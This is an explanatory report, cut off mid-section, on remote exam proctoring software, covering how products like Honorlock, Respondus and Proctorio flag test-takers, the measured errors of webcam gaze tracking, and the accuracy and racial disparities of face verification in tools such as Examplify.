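# Eye Tracking and Room Scans in Remote Exam Proctoring: Privacy, Accuracy and Bias

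## What does remote proctoring software watch, and who decides what counts as suspicious?

Remote proctoring, or online invigilation, means supervising an exam through the test-taker's own camera, microphone and screen, usually while they take it at home. Universities use it for midterms and finals, Duolingo for its English test, the company ATI for nursing tests, and employers for coding tests. *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026) also lists driving tests and professional certification.

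An invigilator in an exam hall can see who is at the desk, what is on it and whether the candidate keeps glancing at a neighbour's paper, but a laptop webcam shows a face, some shoulder and a bit of wall. Remote proctoring tries to make up the difference with an identity check, a room scan, software that checks the video for a face and sometimes for which way it is pointing, and a person who should review whatever the software flags.

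Before 2020, students on online courses regularly took their exams at an approved test centre or library near home, as Hanover Research describes. Remote services existed too: in 2019 the vendor Examity already counted more than 500 colleges and employers as customers. The pandemic then pushed whole universities online. EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, polled institutions in April 2020. By the breakdown in ICAC's *Remote Proctoring Surges during Covid*, 54 percent were using remote proctoring and another 23 percent were planning or considering it. (The sum, 77 percent, still circulates as the share "using or planning to use" it, which is slightly generous.)

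That November, Royce Kimmons and George Veletsianos searched 2,155 American and Canadian college websites for the names of five proctoring vendors, and reported the results in EDUCAUSE Review's *Proctoring Software in Higher Ed* (2021). Nearly 63 percent of the sites mentioned at least one vendor. Respondus appeared on 52 percent, ProctorU on 26, Proctorio on 20, Examity on 18 and Honorlock on 8. A mention suggests that some part of the college had adopted the service, but it is weak evidence of how many students used it. In ACODE's *COVID-19 Exam Software Survey* (2020), 24 of 47 institutions had used a formal proctoring product.

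Those counts are now out of date. Respondus, Proctorio and Honorlock still sell to universities, as does ExamSoft, which supplies its own exam software. Hutchinson and colleagues re-examined Chrome proctoring extensions and the permissions they request, and also found products from ProctorU, PSI, Proctortrack and several smaller firms.

### One exam, from installation to review

In Honorlock, the instructor chooses what to monitor on a settings page. The University of Texas at Austin lists the options as recording the webcam, recording the screen, logging web traffic, requiring a photo, requiring an ID, and requiring a 360-degree room scan. An instructor can select all of these or hardly any, so the same product may monitor two students at the same university very differently.

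According to Honorlock's *Test Taker & Exam Administrator FAQ*, the student installs a Chrome extension and, if the institution wants it, a separate application that detects other programs running on the computer. To verify their identity, the student then holds an ID card up to the webcam or uploads a picture of it. UNLV (the University of Nevada, Las Vegas) explains that software reads the name on the card and compares it with the name in the course system.

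Proctoring software also checks the room. Until recently, students did this by moving the webcam around their surroundings, a step that a student in Ohio challenged in court. Honorlock's default is now one wide-angle smartphone photo of the desk, which the student takes while the webcam records, according to the University of Missouri System's *Requiring an Honorlock Workspace Scan Photo* (August 2026). The older video scan was due to end in fall 2026, with no exact date. Students without a smartphone scan the room with the webcam instead, and after three failed attempts Honorlock's support staff can help them finish the step or bypass it. Some instructors ask for more than a scan. George Mason University offers them the option of a side camera, an external webcam or phone that shows the student's desk and computer screen from an angle.

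During the exam, the software checks the webcam picture for a face and raises a flag if it finds none or more than one. A human proctor may then intervene. A flag marks a moment as possibly improper but is not a finding of cheating. The University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts* also lists a partly covered face, a spike in sound, an attempt to copy text and the words "Hey Siri" as triggers. The exam pauses if the student leaves the frame or the webcam turns off. If a child runs into the room, *Honorlock for Students* advises the student to carry on and email the instructor afterwards.

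After the student submits the exam, Honorlock's proctors review the session and produce a report that timestamps each incident. The instructor opens the recording, jumps to those moments and decides whether there was misconduct. Ohio State University strongly recommends watching every student's recording in full. For a two-hour exam with 200 students, that would take 400 hours, which partly explains the appeal of flags.

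### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

In live proctoring, a person watches the exam in real time, and in recorded proctoring, a person watches the video later. In automated proctoring, software flags events, and whoever reviews the exam starts from the list of flags. Honorlock combines the live and automated forms. The company says a live proctor joins by chat only after the software has raised an alert.

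A live proctor has the same video and sound as the software but can react to things the software has no detector for. Austin Peay State University's *AI Requests & Flags* lists "frequently looking to the side" among the high-risk marks for Honorlock's live proctoring but lists nothing similar among the AI flags. Written categories can be rigid, though. Under an older Examity scheme at Northwestern University, a bathroom break got a yellow flag even when the exam's rules allowed breaks.

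Duolingo's English test is recorded, and proctors review each session afterwards using the webcam video, the screen recording and the test taker's answers. On the exam platform YouTestMe, reviewers also rate the session positive, negative or neutral, and a neutral rating leaves the decision to the exam manager, according to the company's *Record & Review Process*.

Respondus Monitor is an automated system that records the webcam and screen and uses computer vision to generate flags for the instructor and on-screen alerts for the student. It also uses device and network status and the timing of answers as signals. HackerRank's *Proctor Mode* automates proctoring for hiring tests. Before starting the coding test, candidates must grant access to their webcam and screen, unplug extra monitors and go full-screen. The system then takes a webcam image every five seconds and a screenshot every fifteen,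 more often when it detects suspicious activity.

### A face, the same face, and where it points

People tend to call three different computations "facial recognition." Proctorio usefully distinguishes them by what each is meant to determine.

Face detection checks whether a picture contains a face, without identifying whose it is. If a student bends down to pick up a pen, the software may lose sight of the face and mark the student as missing. In *What Flags Are Detected?*, a guide to SmarterProctoring, Drouin describes a looser version that looks for a person instead of a face, for exams in which students look down to write on scratch paper.

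Face verification checks whether two pictures show the same person. Proctorio calls this facial recognition and says it does not do it. Constructor, another vendor, compares the faces in the webcam video throughout the exam with a reference photo from before the start, so a friend who takes over halfway through should trigger a flag. Respondus Monitor makes a similar comparison with whoever appeared at the beginning, which can catch a swap during the exam but cannot, on its own, catch a friend who was there from the start.

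Gaze estimation means computing the direction in which a person is looking or the point they are looking at. If a student faces the laptop while reading notes taped beside the screen, a face detector registers nothing unusual, and only measuring the eyes could detect it. Many products that claim to notice "looking away" do not measure the eyes. Constructor, for example, registers looking away when the head turns slightly to one side.

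Proctorio has described its gaze monitoring inconsistently. In a list of answers to common misconceptions, Proctorio (2020) wrote that it uses "gaze detection" and, a few pages later, that it "does not track eye movements". An administrators' guide from Proctorio (2021) lists "facial-recognition for head & eye movement", although the company rejects both terms elsewhere. Its customers and partners describe something simpler. According to ATI's *Does Proctorio use facial recognition?*, the software treats a test-taker as looking away when no face appears for a set period. YouTestMe's *How to Disable AI-Based Features in Proctorio Live Session* lists "looking away" under a head-movement metric. Proctorio most likely infers gaze from the head, though neither of these sources is the vendor's own technical specification.

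ExamSoft has a separate category for gaze. Its *Tips for A.I.-Assisted Exam Integrity Reviews* explains that an "off screen gaze" mark could mean a student is looking at a cheat sheet on the wall or staring into space while thinking. HackerRank analyses eye and head movements together for a repeated pattern of looking away and returning to type, but only customers who request access get the feature.

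Duolingo has published the most open account of a working gaze model. In *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams*, Shih, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicts a gaze angle for each video frame and a tool that plots each frame as a dot. A proctor who notices an odd glance can select the dots around it, and the timeline highlights the moments when the test taker looked in a similar direction. Eleven proctors tried the tool on 300 sessions and liked it, but the trial tested usability. Accuracy with and without the tool had not yet been compared, and the trial results were not used to certify scores. The model predicts the direction of a person's gaze but can't locate the spot on the screen they are looking at without calibration, which establishes the relative positions of the camera, screen and person. Shih and colleagues therefore warn against judging anyone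 by the plot alone.

| Product | What sets off a "missing" or "looking away" mark | Does it measure the eyes? | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondus Monitor | Face missing or turned away | No gaze flag | Respondus |
| Honorlock | Face missing or partly covered | No gaze flag; live proctors may judge | University of Florida |
| SmarterProctoring | No face, or no person | No gaze flag | Drouin |
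| Constructor Proctor | Head turned slightly sideways | Head position only | Constructor |
| Proctorio | Head movement, or no face for a set time | Accounts conflict | YouTestMe, ATI |
| ExamSoft ExamMonitor | "Off screen gaze" | Separate gaze category | ExamSoft |
| HackerRank Proctor Mode | Repeated looking away, then typing | Yes, with head movement | HackerRank |
| Duolingo's 2024 system | None; a proctor reads the plot | Yes, direction only | Shih and colleagues |

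### From flags to a score

Most instructors first see the flags summarized as a priority score, which rates a whole recording, for example as low, medium or high, to show which ones to open first. Respondus calls its version Review Priority and computes it from weighted flags, some of which have nothing to do with conduct, such as a dropped internet connection. University of Houston's *How to Review Test Videos with Respondus Monitor* warns that tests lasting under a minute are often rated "high", typically because someone was trying out the practice exam. Proctorio's equivalent is a percentage called the suspicion level, which at Cal State Fullerton sorts the class from red at the top to green at the bottom.

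Vendors use the term "false positive" more narrowly than a student would. Respondus gives the example of a detection error, in which the software marks a student as missing although the student's face is in plain view. In this report, a false positive is any flag on someone who did not cheat. That includes flags where the software detected the event correctly, such as a student leaning out of the picture to plug in a charger. A vendor could eliminate every detection error without reducing this second kind of false positive.

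The number of flags also depends on the sensitivity level, and Respondus offers three. Strict adds a flag for a face that is partly out of the picture, Standard (the default) is designed for a student who mostly faces the screen, and Relaxed requires little more than that somebody is there. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Learning Systems Announcements* (2024) notes with approval that instructors choose the level on the results page after the exam, and that the scores and rankings change at once. This is convenient, but it also means that the same recording can carry different flags and a different priority depending on a setting the student never sees.

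In 2020 Proctorio said it flagged behaviour for its "stark irregularity" compared with other attempts at the exam, so the threshold for flagging a student depended partly on how everyone else behaved.

### Three parties and one decision

Vendors say the customer decides what counts as suspicious. Respondus states that its computer vision does not determine or recommend anything. According to Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, the suspicion level stays at zero until an administrator changes the settings. ExamSoft leaves every AI-reviewed session at "Pending Review" until someone at the institution clears it, escalates it or confirms a breach.

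Before a customer decides anything, the vendor has already chosen which events the software can detect, how far a head may turn, and which sensitivity is the default. The institution's administrators then buy the licence and set campus-wide options, and under Respondus they can switch off face comparison altogether. They can also overrule instructors. For example, the provost's rules in the University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* forbid audio recording and camera sweeps of the room, even if an instructor wants them. The instructor chooses the remaining settings for each exam and usually gives the first verdict.

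Suppose a student in an open-book exam is flagged repeatedly for looking down at permitted notes. The vendor's software stopped detecting the student's face, the instructor left the sensitivity on Standard, and the institution licensed the product without a rule for open-book exams, so each can truthfully blame another. The University of Pittsburgh advises against using Proctorio for open-book exams because movement sets off "false flags".

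Some products do not wait for a person. YouTestMe computes a credibility score by taking each violation's share of the session time, multiplying it by a weight, and subtracting the total from 100:

$$E = 100 - \sum_i w_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the percentage of the session that violation $i$ lasted and $w_i$ is its weight. If $E$ falls below a threshold $T$, the system automatically assigns the session a negative conclusion. Suppose a candidate looks away for 4 percent of the exam and looking away has a weight of 3. The score is 88, which passes if the institution set the threshold at 85 but fails if it chose 90.

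Even where the rules leave the decision to a person, a flag may go unreviewed. Meazure Learning says people evaluate only 10 percent of automated flags, though the company sells live proctoring and has a commercial interest in a low figure.

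## How does a webcam estimate where someone is looking, and how large are its errors?

Few proctoring products measure the eyes themselves. Laboratories have done so accurately for decades, but with equipment that no ordinary laptop has.

### Infrared trackers and webcams

A laboratory eye tracker shines infrared light at the face. The light leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and an infrared camera films the reflection and the dark pupil. When the eye turns, the centre of the pupil shifts relative to the reflection, and the tracker converts the gap between them into a point on the screen. Engineers call this method pupil centre corneal reflection.

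Researchers usually give the error as a visual angle, in degrees, because screens and seating distances vary. One degree is about 1 cm on a screen 60 cm from the eyes. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues, 2026) compares a webcam with a reference device, an infrared tracker called the EyeLink 1000 Plus. The EyeLink took 1,000 readings a second while participants kept their heads in a chin-and-forehead rest, and the researchers recalibrated it every 15 sentences. Its calibration error averaged 0.46 degrees, or about half a centimetre at 60 cm.

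A webcam has no infrared lamp and depends on light from the room and the screen, so there may be no steady reflection on the cornea, and the software has to judge the pupil's position against the rest of the face. The picture is also poor for eye tracking. A typical webcam records 1,280 by 720 pixels about 30 times a second, and the eyes fill a small part of each frame. The camera also adjusts its own exposure and colour balance and compresses the video. Nobody running a study over the internet can control this, as Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) point out in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*

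### From a video frame to a gaze direction

The software first finds the face and crops out images of the eyes. *Fusing Complementary Multi-view Features for Screen-Based Eye Tracking* (2026) describes a typical version. MediaPipe, a free Google library, locates the face, and the program saves the whole picture, the face, the left eye and the right eye as four images, each 256 pixels square. When MediaPipe missed a face, the researchers tried two other detectors, and when all three failed, they marked the face by hand. Nobody marks faces by hand during a live exam, so a missed face leaves a gap in the record or triggers a flag.

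The software then estimates head pose, meaning how far the head is turned, nodded or tilted. Eye position alone doesn't determine where someone is looking, because a student who turns her head 20 degrees left and her eyes 20 degrees right is still looking straight ahead.

A model then combines information about the eyes and head into one gaze estimate. Some models learn to estimate gaze from pixels, using large collections of labelled photographs, while others use the positions of facial landmarks. Zhang (2026), in *Deployment-Oriented Session-wise Meta-Calibration for Landmark-Based Webcam Gaze Tracking*, uses 161 landmarks, 76 of them around each eye. The program shifts and rescales the landmarks so that a distant face produces the same pattern as a near one, then measures the distance from the centre of each iris to the eyelids and the corners of the eye.

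Many models estimate only the direction of a person's gaze, such as "12 degrees left of the camera and 5 degrees down". Like Duolingo's model, they need calibration to convert that direction into a point on the screen, because laptops differ in size and people sit in different positions.

### Calibration

The person looks at known points on the screen, usually nine, and the software fits its estimates to them. This also corrects for differences between people's eyes. Zhang's program does it with ridge regression, a form of line fitting that discourages extreme answers. If $e_k$ is the list of numbers that describes the eyes at calibration point $k$, and $y_k$ is that point's true position, the program looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

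$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert y_k - W e_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error at the calibration points. The second penalises large coefficients so that a few noisy points can't produce an extreme mapping. $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. After calibration, the program multiplies each new frame's $e$ by $W$ to get a screen position.

At least one exam tool, a browser plugin called E-Proctor, calibrates by showing the student nine points before the exam begins, according to Bukvic and Zhao's *Analyzing Anti-Cheating Gaze-Tracking Programs* (2023).

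*Proctoring Online Exam Using Eye Tracking* (Yaqub, Mohanty and Suleiman, 2023) tested an existing gaze model, trained on photographs from iPhones and iPads, on computer screens with three people. Calibrating the model to each person cut the error by 42 percent on average, to about 4 cm on a 14-inch laptop. The large errors before calibration are consistent with *EyeTheia* (2026), which notes that models often perform badly when the camera position, viewing distance or screen shape differs from the training photographs, and specifically describes phone photographs as a poor match for laptops. Calibration can also increase the error. When Yaqub and colleagues added the position of the nose to the calibration to account for head turns, one person's error rose from about 5 cm to about 70 cm. The head had probably barely moved during calibration, so the program had little data on how head movement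 affects the estimate.

Vendors would prefer to skip calibration, because it takes time and some students will fail it. *Gaze4HRI* (Sezer, Küçük and colleagues, 2026) tested five published gaze models without calibration on videos of 52 people the models had never seen. When participants looked straight at a slowly moving camera, the best model erred by 5.3 degrees and the worst by more than 22. The experiment used a robot arm and a table, so the figures don't carry over exactly to a laptop. However, the participants sat in a laboratory and followed instructions, conditions that a proctor can't count on.

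### Measured errors

Belopolsky and Perdreau ran the largest recent test of calibrated tracking, with 505 people on their own computers. The tracker, Chiasm, uses a neural network. Right after a nine-point calibration, its error was 2.39 cm, or 2.3 degrees at 60 cm. The participants then looked at a second set of dots, played a three-minute shooting game that encouraged them to move their heads, and looked at the dots again. By then the error had risen to 3.77 cm. The average includes the 9 percent of participants who couldn't get their calibration error below 3 cm in three attempts.

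Both researchers co-founded Chiasm's maker and own shares in it, and the company paid for the study. Their data cleaning matters as much as their financial interest. They discarded any reading that jumped more than 5 cm from the previous good one while a dot was on the screen. That is reasonable when people are told to stare at a dot, but in an exam a jump that large may be the glance at a note that a proctor is looking for.

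For comparison, 101 people did the same tasks with WebGazer, the free program that made webcam tracking popular after 2016. Its makers originally reported an error of about 4.2 degrees. In this study, its error was 4.51 cm at the start and 6.18 cm at the end.

Two other 2026 studies of WebGazer report very different errors. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) recorded a national sample on their own webcams and found a median error of 3.72 degrees, compared with 0.76 in the laboratory. It measured each viewer's distance from where everyone else looked in the same picture, so real differences in attention also count as error. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, found errors of about 10 to 14 degrees in 20 people on a single laptop. They used the 2016 version of the program and asked for one click per calibration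 point, whereas Belopolsky and Perdreau's participants clicked each point twice. They also included readings from the moment a target appeared, while the eyes were still moving towards it. Their figure is probably too pessimistic for current software, but it shows how much a careless set-up can increase the error.

| Study | People and conditions | Error in degrees | Error on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
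| Belopolsky and Perdreau, Chiasm | 505, own computers, calibrated | 2.3 at first, 3.6 after head movement | 2.4 cm, then 3.8 cm |
| Belopolsky and Perdreau, WebGazer | 101, own computers, calibrated | 4.3 at first, 5.9 after head movement | 4.5 cm, then 6.2 cm |
| *Human versus Computer Vision*, WebGazer | National sample, own webcams | 3.7 (median) | Not given |
| Psarra and colleagues, WebGazer | 20, one laptop at 41 cm, calibrated | 9.8 to 13.7 | 7.2 to 10.4 cm |
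| Zhang | 33 sessions at about 100 cm, calibrated | 2.9 with head still, 5.8 overall | 5.1 cm, then 10.1 cm |
| *Fusing Complementary Multi-view Features for Screen-Based Eye Tracking*, one camera | 24 in the dataset, at 60 cm, no glasses | 1.7 to 3.3 by camera position | 1.8 to 3.5 cm |
| Sezer and colleagues, five models | 52, robot's camera, no calibration | 5.3 to 24.3, looking at the camera | Not applicable |

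The conversions between degrees and centimetres assume the stated distance, or 60 cm where people sat as they liked. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang's figure is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight, while most of the others are averages. The low errors in the *Fusing* row were measured on the tenth of participants held back for testing, only two or three people, who were filmed by the same cameras that supplied the training pictures. A reasonable working figure for a calibrated webcam at home is 2 to 6 degrees. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of the field, puts the typical error at 3 to 4.5 degrees.

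Except in the robot study, all these errors are for gaze at points on a screen or in a picture shown on it. Proctors want to know about gaze at points beside the screen, for which the studies provide far less evidence.

When a person stares at one dot, the estimates scatter around a centre that may itself be in the wrong place. In the Chiasm test, the scatter was only about 1 cm, so most of the 2.39 cm error was a steady offset. Averaging over more frames reduces the scatter but not the offset. A student who looks at the bottom corner of the screen for ten seconds can therefore produce ten seconds of consistent but wrong readings.

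### What makes the error larger

Head movement causes much of the error. Zhang's error doubled, from 2.9 to 5.8 degrees, when the test included frames in which people moved their heads. Sezer and colleagues asked participants to point their heads one way and their eyes another. Two models trained on varied photographs, with extreme head poses and 16 kinds of lighting, lost little accuracy. The error of another model, MCGaze, grew by about one degree for every degree between head and eye direction, which is roughly what would happen if it were simply following the head. Such a model would miss a student who looks towards a note without moving their head.

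Every model tested was inaccurate when participants looked down, because the eyelids then cover the eyes. The best model was off by 6.9 degrees when participants looked at the far side of the table and by 15 degrees when they looked at the near side. Test-takers look down often during exams, at keyboards and permitted scratch paper as well as at phones.

A sharper camera doesn't always reduce the error. *EasyEyes* cites earlier work in which an external high-resolution webcam brought the error down to 1.5 degrees, compared with about 4 for WebGazer. But in the Chiasm study, people with external webcams had slightly larger errors than people with built-in ones (2.75 against 2.32 cm), though the difference could be due to chance. Chiasm shrinks every frame to 640 by 480 pixels, which discards any extra detail before the model processes the image. Camera position also seems to matter. In the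 *Fusing* experiment, which compared eight camera positions around the same screen, the worst single camera had twice the error of the best. People who used an external monitor in the Chiasm study also had larger errors than people who used a laptop's own screen (2.87 against 2.29 cm).

Frame rate mostly affects which glances the software detects. When 66 people repeated Serrano-Carot and colleagues' reading experiment at home, their webcams averaged 26 frames a second, and one recorded fewer than 10. At that rate, a glance lasting a fifth of a second occupies about two frames. A faster camera would solve only part of the problem, though. In the laboratory version, the researchers thinned the infrared tracker's readings to match the webcam's rate of about 56 a second, and the webcam data still showed a quarter fewer eye pauses than the tracker data. Because the rates were matched, noise in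 the webcam's position estimates is the more likely cause.

The evidence on lighting is mixed. Belopolsky and Perdreau found no reliable link between the error and the brightness or contrast of the face. Lighting sometimes had a large effect on the uncalibrated models. MCGaze's error was 13 degrees at half brightness and 19 at a tenth of full brightness, while the best model's error stayed between 10 and 12 degrees throughout. The Chiasm users were tested a few minutes after calibrating, in the same light, which may explain the difference. Nobody has shown that a calibration made in daylight stays accurate under a desk lamp.

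Glasses have a clearer effect. In the Chiasm study, the 42 people who wore them had an error of 2.90 cm at the start, compared with 2.36 cm for everyone else. The gap had widened by the end, when the errors were 4.95 cm and 3.73 cm. Yaqub and colleagues attributed the difference to light from the screen reflecting off the lenses. Serrano-Carot and colleagues screened out people who needed glasses, and the *Fusing* study had participants take theirs off, so an exam board can't learn much from either set of results about students who need glasses to read the questions.

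Errors also grow with time. *WEBEYETRACK* (2025), which presents a browser tracker that adapts to each user from a few samples, shows the estimates drifting over a 20-minute session. The Chiasm experiment lasted 14 minutes. Serrano-Carot and colleagues updated the webcam's calibration every 15 sentences in one experiment and every 25 in another. A two-hour exam calibrated only at the start would run much longer without recalibration than any of these experiments.

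The effect of distance on accuracy is harder to determine, because the studies at 41, 60 and 100 cm used different software. A face further away covers fewer pixels, which should reduce accuracy. The *Fusing* system performed well at varying distances, but it was designed to combine several cameras. Distance certainly changes the angles themselves, which causes problems even for a perfect eye tracker.

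### A note beside the screen

Take a laptop screen 31 cm wide and a student whose eyes are 60 cm away, level with the middle of it. The angle between the centre of the screen and a point $x$ cm to the side, seen from distance $d$, is

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)$$

The edge of the screen is 15.5 cm from the centre, or 14.5 degrees away in viewing angle. A note taped 5 cm beyond the edge is 18.9 degrees from the centre. The software therefore has to distinguish between looking at the last word on a line and looking at the note when the two are 4.4 degrees apart, and an error of 4 degrees is common for a webcam.

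Suppose the vendor puts the cut-off at 16.7 degrees, halfway between the edge of the screen and the note. In Serrano-Carot and colleagues' laptop experiment, with heads in a chin rest, the horizontal error averaged close to zero because errors on the left and right of the screen cancelled out, but its standard deviation was 3.26 degrees. If the errors follow a bell curve of that width, about 25 percent of readings would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, whether the student was looking at the edge of the screen or at the note.

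Real errors also tend to go in one direction. Studies by Belopolsky and Perdreau and by Serrano-Carot and colleagues both found that estimates near the sides of the screen fall too close to the middle. The software would therefore often record a look at the note as a look at the screen. A vendor can compensate by moving the cut-off inwards, but the software then counts more innocent looks at the edge of the screen as looking away.

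These angles change when the student moves. If she leans back until her eyes are 80 cm from the screen, the note is at 14.4 degrees, almost exactly where the edge of the screen was before. If she leans in to 45 cm, the edge is at 19 degrees, where the note was before. Software that applies one fixed angle without estimating distance would miss her reading the note in the first case and flag her for reading the exam in the second.

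Bigger movements are much easier to detect. A sheet of paper 20 cm beyond the edge of the screen lies at 30.6 degrees, about 16 degrees outside the screen, so a decent calibrated tracker should usually detect someone looking at it. But people also tend to turn their heads when they look that far away, so a simple head-position check might have caught it without eye tracking.

### What Duolingo's proctors see

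Duolingo's gaze plot avoids part of this problem because proctors use it to find looks similar to one they have already noticed. Each dot is the tip of a fixed-length arrow pointing in the estimated gaze direction, projected onto a plane, so similar looks appear close together.

Detecting repeated looks at the same spot requires consistent estimates more than accurate ones. If the model places everything 5 degrees too far left for one test taker, its estimates of her looks at one spot on the wall will still cluster together, although they may spread out if she shifts in her chair. A tight cluster shows only that she looked somewhere repeatedly, which people also do when they think.

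In the usability trial, Shih and colleagues asked the proctors whether they felt confident that the tool gave them correct information. The proctors' answers were positive, but nobody had checked whether the information was correct, so the answers show only that they trusted the tool.

The paper proposes an experiment to compare the accuracy of a proctor working alone, the software working alone with a cut-off, and a proctor using the plot. Shih and colleagues expected the software alone to perform poorly. The plot is worth using only if the proctor using it does better than both of the others. A panel of proctors would review every stretch of video that any of the three had marked, and the majority's view would count as the truth. The panel would never see a look away that all three had missed, so the measured share of looks detected would be too high. The panel would also judge from the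 same webcam video, with no independent record of where the eyes pointed. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a follow-up in a controlled room with a calibrated camera and screen.

### Detectors tested on a handful of videos

Some published systems also infer cheating directly from gaze. Yaqub and colleagues built one that blurs or masks the student's face for privacy, leaves the eyes visible and marks any frame in which the gaze seems to leave the screen. They collected five videos and reported results on three, each two to three minutes long and showing a different person. The participants had instructions on how to act out an exam and attempt to cheat.

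Using gaze alone, the system found between 49 and 68 percent of the frames that the researchers had labelled as abnormal, and 86 to 96 percent of the frames it marked were in fact abnormal. The published rates imply that participants were behaving abnormally in about half of all frames, far more than in any real exam. They also imply that the system marked roughly 2 to 11 percent of the normal frames. Because a real exam would have a much higher proportion of normal frames, many more of the marks would be wrong.

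The researchers had also widened the area that counted as off-screen to allow for the tracker's error, which raised the share of abnormal frames caught from 13 to 88 percent in an earlier check. The share then fell to between 49 and 68 percent on the three test videos, which suggests that results from so few people are a poor guide to how well the method will work on others.

Other test sets in this field are also small. Yaqub and colleagues report that Masud and colleagues (2022) tested a cheating classifier on 20 clips, each a few seconds long. The classifier was at least 80 percent accurate on the shortest clips and 60 to 80 percent accurate on the longest, which had 250 frames (about eight seconds at normal webcam speed). Yaqub and colleagues call their own work preliminary and say the field lacks a public collection of exam videos.

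Commercial systems presumably have far more recordings to learn from, but their makers have published little about accuracy. Duolingo's paper gives no gaze error in degrees. Bukvic and Zhao quote a description in which Respondus says its software determines the position of the face relative to the webcam, but the description gives no error rate. Other proctoring vendors may have published one. The companies that advertise measured errors, such as Chiasm and iMotions, sell eye tracking to researchers, who can discard a bad recording and test another participant.

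## How reliable are the checks that the right person is present?

Researchers know far more about how often face recognition fails than about how often gaze tracking does, mainly because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of face recognition algorithms on very large photo collections. However, those photos come from visas, police files and airports rather than from exams. Exam software must also detect a face and count the people in view before it can verify whose face it sees, and the check can fail at any of these steps.

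### Posters, pets and a hand on the chin

A face detector typically draws a box around anything in the picture that resembles a face and gives each box a confidence score. The software drops boxes that score below a cut-off. If none remain, it raises a missing-face alert, and if two remain, it raises a second-person alert. Because the software often counts people by counting faces, it misses a roommate who is facing the wall and may count a face on a film poster as a person.

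NIST (2021) found that its own test images included faces on T-shirts, in tattoos and in photographs on the wall behind the subject. Correcting for unsuitable images lowered every algorithm's miss rate. A poster is a particular problem in an exam because it stays on the wall for two hours and can trigger the same alert repeatedly. Software could ignore a second face that never moves, but the simplest solution is for the student to take the poster down, provided someone tells them in time.

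Pets can set off either alert. A cat in front of the camera can hide the student, and a detector with a low cut-off may count a cat beside the student as a second face because it has two eyes and a nose. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often this happens in exams, so it may be a common problem or a rare one that people remember.

A student who rests a hand on their chin while thinking hides the jaw and perhaps the mouth, so the software may score the face too low and mark the student as missing. Good software can still work when the lower face is covered. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page on which the face recognition company reports NIST's results, includes a 2023 test with masks drawn digitally over airport photos. The masks raised the lowest rate of failure to match the right person from 0.15 percent to 0.72 percent, which is still small. However, the test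 measured some of the world's best verification algorithms, and the detector in a proctoring product may be much simpler. Some products, such as Honorlock, also flag partly covered faces on purpose, so those alerts are not malfunctions.

A vendor can't fix all of these errors with one setting. Lowering the detection cut-off finds more half-hidden students but also more posters and cats, so the software gives fewer missing-face alerts and more second-person alerts.

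### Similarity and the threshold

Verification involves a similar compromise. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, describes the steps in the talk *Face Recognition*. The software finds and aligns the face in each of two photos, and a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers called a template. The software then compares the two templates to get a similarity score $s$, and treats the photos as showing the same person if $s$ reaches a threshold $T$.

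Two error rates follow from the choice of $T$:

$$\text{FNMR}(T) = P(s < T \mid \text{same person})$$

$$\text{FMR}(T) = P(s \geq T \mid \text{different people})$$

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that the software wrongly rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts. Raising the match threshold $T$ keeps out more impostors but also rejects more honest students. Either rate means little without the other, because software that accepted everybody would have an FNMR of zero.

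Grother describes the threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets. He notes that Apple claims an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, the face unlock on its phones. A phone can be that strict because an owner it rejects can type a passcode, but a student rejected five minutes before a final may have no such alternative.

### The model inside Examplify

The best-known technical study of face verification in exam software, *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), is now several years old. It examined four programs used for law exams in the United States. The most popular was ExamSoft's Examplify, which 99 of the top 180 law schools used. Examplify compared the student with an existing photo before the exam and, if the institution chose, at intervals during it. A failed comparison at the start could keep the student out, and a later failure sent the exam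 to a human reviewer.

The researchers took the program apart and found that it used face-api.js, a free face recognition library, with publicly available ready-made models. They then tested face-api.js and four other freely available models on four photo collections. To imitate a check against an old ID card, they usually took the earliest photo of each person as the reference and compared it with up to 50 later photos of the same person. To measure the false match rate (FMR), they compared the reference with photos of 50 other people.

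| Collection | Kind of photo | FNMR of face-api.js | FMR of face-api.js | FNMR, Black subjects | FNMR, White subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | Government photos of incarcerated people | 0.66% | 21% | 0.57% | 1.1% |
| Multi-PIE | Taken for research, controlled poses and lighting | 9.2% | 19% | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| LFWA+ | Uncontrolled, everyday conditions | 22% | 0.69% | 23% | 22% |
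| VGGFace2 | Found by image search | 14% | 0.42% | 20% | 13% |

Burgess and colleagues give the average FNMR as 11.47 percent, which means about one honest student in nine would be wrongly rejected. That is the mean of four very different rates, and only Multi-PIE's was close to it. The average FMR, calculated the same way, is about 10 percent. In MORPH-II, the model wrongly rejected hardly anyone but accepted one stranger in five. A likely reason is that the photographers used much the same pose and background for everyone, which would make photos of different people more alike.

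The other models were no better overall. VGG-Face seems the least likely to reject the right person, with an average false non-match rate (FNMR) of 3 percent, but it accepted about two-thirds of strangers. Burgess and colleagues call models of this kind "security theatre". ArcFace accepted far fewer strangers in three of the four collections, but it wrongly rejected between 11 and 24 percent of the right people.

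A more recent reference photo didn't reduce face-api.js's errors on Multi-PIE, a dataset with photos of the same people from several sessions. Its false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of same-person pairs it failed to match, was 10 percent for photos taken one session apart and 8.3 percent for photos taken three sessions apart.

### Turned heads and changed light

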